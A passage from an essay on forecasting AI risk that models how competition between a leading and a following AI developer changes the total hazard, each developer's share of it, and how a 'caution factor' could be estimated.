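In the earlier example with constant hazards of 3 percent a month for the leader and 1 percent for the follower, the total risk was 51 percent and the leader accounted for three quarters of it. If competition multiplies both hazards by 1.5, the total rises to 66 percent and the leader's share stays at three quarters. If competition instead triples the follower's hazard and leaves the leader's unchanged, the total is also 66 percent, but the leader's share falls to half. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much competition raises the total risk and still disagree about whether the leader dominates it.

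Competition also widens the gap between the risk that comes from the follower's system and the amount by which risk would fall if the follower left the race. When both hazards are 1.5 times as high, the follower's system accounts for about 17 of the 66 percentage points of total risk. But if the follower left and the leader became careful again, the total would fall by 24 points, to 42 percent. The drop is larger than the follower's share because the follower's presence also makes the leader less careful, which raises the risk from the leader's system.

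The main danger in using a caution factor is counting competition twice. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent risk estimate already assumes a full-speed takeoff, so a forecaster who starts from it should not raise it because rivals are close. Lowering it makes more sense if there is good reason to expect a slower race. A hazard estimate based on a developer's ordinary safety practices may need to be higher if competition could weaken those practices.

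Forecasters could estimate the factor by comparing a developer's behavior under different conditions, such as whether it spends less time testing a model when a rival has just taken the lead. The lead has passed between companies often enough to provide several cases. However, a shorter testing period could also mean the company has automated its tests. Without such data, forecasters could reasonably repeat the estimate with a factor of 1 and a factor of 2 for each developer and see whether the leader's share changes enough to matter.
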